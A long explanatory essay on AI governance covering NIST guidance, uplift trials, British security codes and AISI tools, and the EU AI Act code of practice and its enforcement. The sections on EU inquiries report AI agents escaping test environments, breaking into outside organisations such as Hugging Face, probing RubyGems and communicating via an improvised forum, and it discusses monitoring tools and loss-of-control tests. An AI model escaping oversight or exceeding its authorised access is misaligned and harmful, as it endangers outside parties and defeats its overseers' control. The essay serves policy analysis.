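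Standards bodies can base a standard on guidance, which gives buyers and auditors something definite to check. In the United States, NIST began a pilot project in March 2025 to write "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can develop further. The first two topics are testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Starting from a complete draft should save time, but whoever writes it has a large influence on the resulting standard. Britain's code on AI security began as government guidance and has already become a European standard.

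### A hospital chatbot under the NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. A hospital could use it, for example, when planning a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines and wound care after they go home. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which it divides into 72 more specific outcomes.

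The hospital *governs* the risk by deciding who is responsible. It might give the chief nurse the authority to switch the chatbot off, require the supplier to announce changes to the underlying model, and set aside staff time for checking answers. This function applies throughout the chatbot's life, because the other three functions depend on someone having the authority and resources to carry them out.

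Staff *map* the risk by describing who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong. They may realise that some patients will write in Spanish, that others will ask about chest pain instead of calling an ambulance, and that the chatbot cannot see a patient's medical record. They may also conclude at this stage that a printed leaflet and a telephone line would work better.

To *measure* the risk, the hospital asks the chatbot 500 realistic questions and has nurses grade the answers. The nurses find six dangerous answers, a rate of 1.2%. Four of the six were responses to the 50 questions in Spanish, a rate of 8%, compared with 0.4% for the 450 questions in English, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. If patients ask 20,000 questions a month in the same proportions, the hospital should expect about 240 dangerous answers a month.

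To *manage* the risk, the hospital decides what to do about these results. It could send every question in Spanish to a bilingual nurse, block questions about doses, or cancel the project. If it goes ahead, it should keep sampling real conversations and have a plan for contacting patients who received bad advice.

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide what rate of dangerous answers is acceptable. That makes sense because the framework also covers film recommendations and factory robots. But two hospitals could both use the framework, follow the same steps, get the same results and make opposite decisions.

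President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. No revised edition seems to have appeared. In September 2026 NIST still listed the framework on its main page, along with a concept note for a critical infrastructure version.

### Generative AI, misuse and benchmarks

NIST calls such tailored versions profiles. Its profile for generative AI, published in July 2024 as AI 600-1, covers 12 risks and lists more than 200 suggested actions. Several risks apply to the hospital. One is "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a model presents confidently, such as an invented maximum dose. Another is that people trust the system too much, as a nurse might after reading a hundred good answers in a row. A hospital could do little about some of the other risks, including help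 with chemical or biological weapons.

NIST addressed those dangers in a separate draft for developers of powerful models, AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft recommends that a developer predict how people might misuse a model before building it, and protect the model from theft because a thief could remove the safeguards. The developer should also measure the risk of misuse and release the model only once that risk is under control. After the release, the developer should watch for misuse and tell the public what it has done. NIST published a second version in January 2025, days before Trump took office, and does not seem to have completed it.

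A later draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 and says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a suitable benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

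The reporting matters because readers can give a small difference too much weight. If one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 78%, each score has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so the result does not show which model is better. NIST notes, in a list of open questions about AI measurement, that some benchmark results are presented without error bars. Many evaluations also lack a human baseline, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% is better or worse than a trained person would score.

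Some of this advice now has international support. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of key practices from a network of government bodies that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Agreement on methods could save developers from repeating a test in a slightly different form for each government, although it would not oblige any government to accept another's results.

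No standard benchmark would cover everything the hospital needs to know. NIST has also drafted a method, the TEVV-Athlon, for organisations that want to design their own assessments (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It has four stages, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from ANSI, which coordinates American standards work. As in a decathlon, the system goes through several events, each providing data on something the organisation wants to measure. The hospital might combine a written test with a trial in which volunteers play confused or frightened patients.

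NIST is also working on security. The National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) describes a draft that fits AI into the agency's widely used cybersecurity framework. NIST (2026) has released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with an index for attacks on agents. The agency also plans to update its general advice on responding to cyberattacks, after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

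| NIST document | Subject | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system | Published January 2023 |
| AI 600-1 | Generative AI | Published July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| IR 8596 | AI and cybersecurity | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, comments closed March 2026 |
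| AI 200-2 | Custom-built evaluations (TEVV-Athlon) | First draft, comments closed October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems | Draft, comments close 18 December 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | First draft, comments close 22 February 2027 |

A developer can still use a good idea from a draft before NIST approves the final wording. But a lawyer or purchasing officer will hesitate to base a contract on a text that may change, so most of the ways guidance gains force work better for finished documents.

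### Measuring uplift

The newest draft, SP 2400-801, covers how to measure uplift, the help that people get from a model. NIST renumbered its catalogue of attacks from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102 when it updated the document. If it is following the same pattern here, SP 2400-801 has replaced AI 800-1, the broader draft on misuse, which NIST may have put aside.

A benchmark can measure a model's knowledge of how to carry out a laboratory procedure, but not whether a beginner could carry it out with the model's help. As *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains, uplift studies are therefore usually randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random which volunteers may use the model.

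*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports one of the largest such trials. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. This comparison matters because the risk from a model depends on what it adds to the help people can already find.

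The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial, was whether a participant completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%. It would probably have missed a smaller effect that a government would want to know about, such as a doubling of the number of successful beginners.

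The results for individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, or it may have more than doubled it.

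Choosing the main measure in advance limits the temptation to quote whichever result suits an argument, such as the completion rates to play down the danger or the cell-growing result to stress it. Researchers also have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty, because even a useful model will appear to make little difference if almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds. Recording how far each participant got is more informative than recording a pass or fail, and in this trial the AI group tended to get further.

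A trial also doesn't show why its participants succeeded or failed. Many people expected beginners to fail because laboratory work requires practical skill that text cannot teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause. Newer models were more accurate. If wrong advice was a major obstacle, repeating the trial with the models of late 2026 could produce a larger effect, so a developer should not cite the 2025 result as evidence that its current model is safe. But more accurate advice may not be enough for someone who cannot keep cells alive, and only another trial would show whether it is.

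Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies and found that the speed of AI development causes many of the difficulties in these studies. A developer may update a model halfway through a study, and participants get better at using AI from one year to the next. People in the comparison group may also use AI without permission. Suppose 60% of people succeed with a model and 40% without it. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses the model, that group's success rate rises to 44%. The measured uplift then falls from 20 points to 16, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

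The remedies practitioners propose include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that record the exact version of everything a study used. Researchers could then repeat a trial on each new generation of models and compare the results. Shared tasks have a drawback in biology, because a published list of the steps that best predict success in making a virus could also help someone who wanted to make one.

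Laboratory trials are also too slow to run on every model, since each takes months and developers release new models every few weeks. A government might therefore run quick benchmarks on every model and save full trials for when scores rise sharply. It would also need occasional trials to check that the benchmarks still predict what people can do.

### British security advice and testing tools

The British government's main guidance on AI security is the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which DSIT published in January 2025. It is voluntary, although many of its provisions use the word "shall". Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal and divide responsibility among its developers, its operators and those who control its data.

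Some of the provisions are specific. For example, a developer that shares parts of a model should publish a cryptographic hash for each one, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A recipient such as a hospital could then compute the code for its own copy and compare the two to check whether anyone had tampered with the model in transit. Other principles are broader, such as making staff aware of threats.

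The government wrote the code intending to turn it into an international standard, and took it to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and universities. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. A technical specification needs only ETSI's approval, but a European standard goes to a vote of national standards bodies across Europe, which must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

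British guidance became a European standard in about a year, although Britain had left the EU. Following the standard is voluntary and does not automatically satisfy a company's duties under the EU's AI Act. But buyers anywhere can now cite the standard by number in a contract, which is simpler than negotiating each precaution separately.

The code is narrower in scope than AI safety. It is meant to protect AI systems from attackers, who might corrupt training data or hide instructions in a document that a model will read. A system could be very secure against such attacks and still deceive its operator or help a customer plan a crime.

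AISI's published testing tools cover more of those dangers. It released Inspect, free software for evaluating AI models, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect needs a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them and a method of scoring the answers. If the model has to run commands on a computer, Inspect can confine them to an isolated environment. AISI also supports a public collection of ready-made tests, as well as ControlArena, software for experiments on whether a monitoring system can stop an AI agent from secretly doing something harmful.

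Software can spread a practice more effectively than a document, because a busy researcher is more likely to accept a sensible default setting than to read 50 pages of advice. Laboratories that use the same program can also repeat each other's tests. But a mistake in a widely used test may affect every laboratory that relies on it, and their matching results would give false reassurance.

AISI has also published advice on testing safeguards against misuse. AISI recommends that developers first state what their safeguards are meant to prevent, then collect evidence and judge whether it is sufficient. Stating the aim first makes it harder to call a safeguard successful just because it stopped the attacks testers happened to try. AISI also advises developers to plan to repeat the assessment after release, since attackers will keep finding new methods.

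In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued advice on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving an agent only the access it needs and keeping people in control of important actions. A hospital, for example, might let an agent suggest appointment times but require a receptionist to confirm each booking. If an attacker tricked the agent, the agent could make bad suggestions but could not cancel patients' operations.

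The National Cyber Security Centre was one of the six agencies. Less than three months later, AISI gave its agents open internet access and had no system for monitoring them during the hacking exercise that led to attacks on real people. The joint advice was meant for organisations using agents in ordinary work, and AISI had reasons to give its agents more freedom in a test. Still, the incident shows how easily an expert organisation can leave out precautions that other experts have just recommended.

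### How many organisations use the documents

Nobody has a complete count of the organisations that use this guidance, because they do not have to register. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey in which about a third of organisations said that NIST's framework had influenced their decisions on responsible AI. That is a considerable share for a voluntary document, but the influence could range from a single meeting to a full testing programme. Organisations already interested in the subject are also more likely to answer the survey.

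In a 2024 survey for DSIT, conducted before the code, nearly half of the British businesses that used or planned to use AI had no security practices specifically for it. Repeating the survey could show whether that share has fallen, but a fall might be due to high-profile attacks or pressure from customers rather than the code.

Even accurate figures on the use of guidance would not show that it makes systems safer. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials certificates make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. A difference this large is probably due in part to the required protections, which block many common attacks, but organisations that seek a certificate are probably also more careful in other ways. Nobody seems to have published even this kind of comparison for NIST's AI framework.

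NIST has begun to consider how to find out more. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a report for the agency by the economist Julia Lane (2026), which found that AI standards often lack clear metrics. Lane proposes that standards developers use a "theory of change", which sets out each step by which a standard is supposed to produce a benefit. For the hospital, the steps might be that staff read the guidance, test the chatbot in Spanish, find the dangerous answers and send those questions to a nurse, so that fewer patients come to harm. An evaluator could then see which step failed. For example, clearer guidance would not help if staff ran the test but managers ignored the result.

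A large hospital group could test whether the framework reduces the number of dangerous answers its chatbots give, which surveys of the framework's use cannot establish. It could choose half of its hospitals at random, help them apply the framework to their chatbots, and let the others continue as before. After six months, nurses could grade a sample of answers from each hospital without knowing which hospital the answers came from.

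## The European Union's code of practice and its testing powers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is tied much more closely to law than NIST's advice is. Following NIST's advice fulfils a legal duty only where a contract or state law gives that advice some force. Signing the EU code is also voluntary, but the code explains how to meet duties that the AI Act places on companies whether or not they sign. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

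### Legal duties and three ways to meet them

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build products on it. These two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

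Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that store it against attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models.

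These duties are broad, and Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. The code is far more detailed, with two chapters on Article 53 (Transparency and Copyright) and one on Article 55 (Safety and Security).

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But a company that signs the code without following it has not proved its compliance. Even following the Copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, because the courts ultimately decide what that law requires.

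A company that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain any gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Officials will therefore probably judge a company's measures against the code even if it has not signed.

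A harmonised standard would give companies stronger protection than the code. A European standards body writes one at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers unless somebody shows otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to exist yet.

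| Route | What the provider has to show | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It carried out the code's measures | The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but can still find a breach |
| Other means | Its own measures meet the Act's duties | The Commission assesses those measures individually |
| Harmonised standard | It meets the standard | The law presumes compliance with the duties that the standard covers |

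### One model under the Safety and Security chapter

Suppose a developer that has signed the code expects a model it is training to pass the 10²⁵ threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to launch the model in the EU on 1 June. It then needs a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must finalise this framework within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before the launch. The developer therefore has until 29 March, and it must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising the framework.

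In the framework, the developer names the people responsible for each risk and sets out when it will run quick tests during training. It also has to forecast when its models will reach a more dangerous level than any has reached so far. A developer that regularly underestimates its progress would leave a written record of its mistakes.

The developer then lists the risks, drawing on research, past incidents and official advice. The list must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The developer also describes how each risk could lead to harm. In one of Heron's scenarios, a criminal gang uses the model to break into a water company's network. In another, an agent running on Heron leaves a test environment and attacks outsiders.

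To analyse the first scenario, the developer studies earlier attacks on water companies and tests Heron without its safeguards. Heron breaks into 12 of 40 simulated networks. The developer must also estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. The code accepts this estimate as a number, a score or a description in words, so two companies could report similar dangers in ways that are hard to compare.

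The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached. Suppose Heron's developer has decided that a model needs much stronger safeguards if it can break into at least 40% of the networks. Heron's 30% is below that, but the code also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. Heron reaches the higher level if the developer adds ten percentage points, but not if it adds five.

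The developer chooses both the threshold and the margin, although it must justify them. This is probably the chapter's greatest weakness, because a company under pressure to launch has a reason to set them so that its model passes. The AI Office sees the justification and can challenge it, but would need the expertise to show that a different number was right.

Heron's developer chooses the larger margin and adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. For the first month, it also decides to sell Heron only to customers it has checked. Heron now succeeds on one of the 40 networks. The developer has testers attack the filter. If they can easily defeat it, the developer must improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. The developer also has to protect the model's files from theft.

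Before the launch, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes Heron, gives the test results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so Heron can go on sale on 1 June even if officials have not finished reading it. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for approval.

Outside testers must also evaluate Heron, unless it is as safe as a model already assessed or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. After the launch, the developer must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to Heron's most advanced versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. It may not take action against evaluators who test responsibly and in good faith, and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These terms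 are more generous to researchers than the known terms of the American and British testing agreements, but the developer still selects the evaluators, under criteria that it must publish.

In September, an agent running on Heron seriously disrupts a water company's control system. Under the code, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that Heron was involved. It would have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach without such disruption. It must then send updates until the incident is over, and a final report afterwards. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That removes one reason not to report, but a report could still lead to an investigation.

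### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for frontier models. The safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models pose a systemic risk, so fewer than 21 of them have to follow it in practice.

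xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions excessive and other parts of the code harmful to innovation. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code, which its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Parts of the code support his second point, such as the forecasts of future risk levels and the limit of 30 business days on delaying an evaluator's publication, neither of which the Act mentions. But Meta could have signed one chapter, as xAI did, and its refusal did not exempt it from the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

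The list also omits every major Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A company's absence does not show that it considered and rejected the code. These absences still matter because CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. The AI Act covers Chinese models on the EU market, but the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

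The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the code discuss how to apply it consistently. If one developer thinks a new version of a model needs a full Model Report and another thinks a short update is enough, they can settle the question there before it becomes a dispute. Companies also learn early how the AI Office, as enforcer, interprets the code. They can use the taskforce to argue for lenient interpretations, and outsiders could check this more easily if it published each company's positions.

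### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission can use its new powers in stages. If an employee of Heron's developer wanted to tell the AI Office that the company had left some bad test results out of its Model Report, the employee could use the AI Office's secure reporting tool, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes.

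The AI Office would probably talk to the developer first, then formally request the missing results. The developer must answer this request. If it does not, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine the developer for a false or incomplete answer.

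The Commission can evaluate Heron itself or appoint independent experts to do it if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through the internet or by other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Neither CAISI nor AISI has these powers.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also alert the Commission to a model if a simple majority of its members agree. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, an alert allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask for corrective measures. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk.

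Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether this means the Commission can remove a model from the market, partly because they differ on what counts as removal. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that it cannot, and that fines are its strongest power. In practice this is close to the truth, because officials cannot turn Heron off themselves. They would depend on the developer to obey, and could fine it if it refused. Scannell also points out that a restriction in Europe might achieve little if people could still reach the model on the internet. This would be especially true of an open-weight model.

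The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, according to Euractiv. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about their compliance with copyright rules.

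In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

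The Commission sent both companies more questions in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said officials had "only sent requests for information" and were still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, found a breach or imposed a fine.

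One likely subject is incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face but did not file reports on two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempted attack and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

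The law leaves unclear whether OpenAI had to report these cases. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An attempted hack that steals and damages nothing may not qualify. The code, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but the company could argue that a failed attempt is not a breach or that the breach was not serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

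Under a narrow definition, the AI Office would miss useful warnings. An agent that tries to break into a software registry and fails may succeed after the developer's next upgrade. But developers run so many tests that an office with a few dozen technical staff could not examine a report on every strange action. The Commission could ask for immediate reports on any unauthorised action against an outside system, and a short periodic summary of other strange actions.

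### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a more basic defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so some lawyers argue that the Act did not cover the attack. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The drafters probably meant planned trials, such as testing a medical system with real patients. They did not say what happens when a model gets out of a test that the company intended to be closed.

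MLex reports that the Commission has suggested that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission intends to decide case by case. An introductory passage of the Act partly supports this view. It says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot could fall outside this exemption. That is harder to argue for a model that the company is only testing.

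The Commission could also argue that the escape turned a laboratory test into a test in real-world conditions. This argument fits the facts well, since Hugging Face was a real company with real users. But a court might hesitate to punish a developer for a real-world test it did not intend to run.

A third argument concerns the duty to assess risks. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Safety and Security chapter, companies should evaluate a model before its release and protect it from theft during development. If a company later sells the model, it should explain in its Model Report what went wrong in earlier tests and what it changed. The Commission could therefore examine the incident as evidence of the company's risk management, without claiming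 that the Act applied to the experiment at the time. This argument would be much weaker for a model that the company never released.

The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover models that escape from tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such cases.

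The purpose of the exemption supports a middle position. It lets researchers experiment without paperwork when their work cannot affect anyone else, and that reason no longer applies once an agent attacks an outside company. But the Act is written around the moment a product reaches the market, and the most capable models can now do harm weeks or months before then. An amendment requiring developers to report escapes and secure their test environments, whatever they later did with the model, would be clearer than an elaborate argument about what it means to place a model on the market.

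### The people and tests behind the powers

A right to evaluate models is of little use without staff who can do it. The European Commission's AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. These are probably largely the same people. In September 2026 they had to deal with several incidents at once, as well as frameworks and reports from every major signatory.

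In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about test results and the computing power used in training. If Heron's developer reported that the model broke into 12 of 40 networks when the true number was 20, only someone who reran the test or saw the original records would know.

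The Commission is buying some of this capacity. In 2025 it opened its €9.08 million tender for technical help with assessing systemic risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes six lots. Five concern kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- cybersecurity
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

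Contractors for these lots have to work out how harm could occur, build or adapt tests for it, and help the AI Office run them. For loss of control, a contractor might build a simulated office in which an agent could copy itself to another computer, and measure how often it tries. The sixth lot is for software that runs AI agents through many different tests and records what they do.

The lots average about €1.5 million. The whole tender is worth less than two months of AISI's budget, so the contractors will have to build on existing tests and software where they can. Cyber tests could also become outdated as quickly as AISI's Zero Energy network did, perhaps before a contractor delivers them. Tests for manipulation may last longer, because researchers are still working out how to measure it.

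### Whether the code has changed what companies do

The main developers had safety frameworks before the code existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta, which later refused to sign the code, in February 2025. The code therefore cannot be the reason these frameworks exist, although it may have influenced their contents.

The code may have prompted Google DeepMind to add harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final code listed it among its four compulsory risks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks it tracks under its own framework, but as a signatory of the code it now has to assess manipulation for the AI Office. xAI published a finished framework in August 2025, a few weeks after it signed the safety chapter, but it had already released a draft that February.

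The timing of these changes fits the code as a cause, but it fits other causes equally well. The legal duties took effect only 23 days after the Commission published the code, so comparing documents from before and after that summer would measure the combined effect of both. Companies that refused to sign the code cannot show what would have happened without the law, because the law binds them too. California then passed its own law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2026. The code also drew heavily on what the leading companies were already doing, so a company's framework may resemble the code because the code was modelled on it.

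Outsiders cannot see much of the best evidence. Signatories send the AI Office complete frameworks and Model Reports, but the code asks them to publish only summaries, and only where this would help reduce systemic risk. A developer might therefore have greatly improved its testing to satisfy the AI Office without changing anything on its website.

Public evidence suggests that signing the code's safety chapter does not guarantee strong safeguards. All four companies in FAR.AI's comparison had signed it, yet attackers could cheaply defeat the safeguards on the Google and xAI models. Companies have also met their legal duties unevenly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but Euractiv found that many companies had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, a year after the Act began to require them.

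Researchers could learn more by studying practices that are in the code but not in the Act or California's law. Good candidates are forecasts of when a company's models will reach the next risk level and free access for outside evaluators to model versions with few safeguards. If signatories adopted these practices after July 2025 and Meta did not, the code would be a more likely cause than the law. With so few companies, a single exception could change the result, so researchers would also need to ask staff why their company made each change. The AI Office is best placed to do this because it has the unpublished reports and can require companies to answer questions about how they comply.

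## Whether companies follow voluntary guidance and commitments

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice would have legal duties on the same subjects even if they had not signed. The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to President Trump in September 2026 mostly had no such law behind them. They are therefore a better test of whether a request alone changes what companies do.

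"Compliance" can mean that a company does what a government asked, that it publishes evidence of doing so, or that it acts because of the request. Suppose a government asks developers to watch for employees who try to steal a model's weights, or parameters. Company A has done this for years but never mentions it publicly. Company B starts a programme after the request and announces it. Company C announces a programme but never hires anyone to run it. Only B changed its conduct because of the request. A researcher who reads company websites would credit B and C but not A, although A protects its models better than C does.

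### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports so that companies would control their own scores. A company got one point on a question if its documents showed that it had done what the question described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently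 scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple got four points (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the search ended.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
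| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
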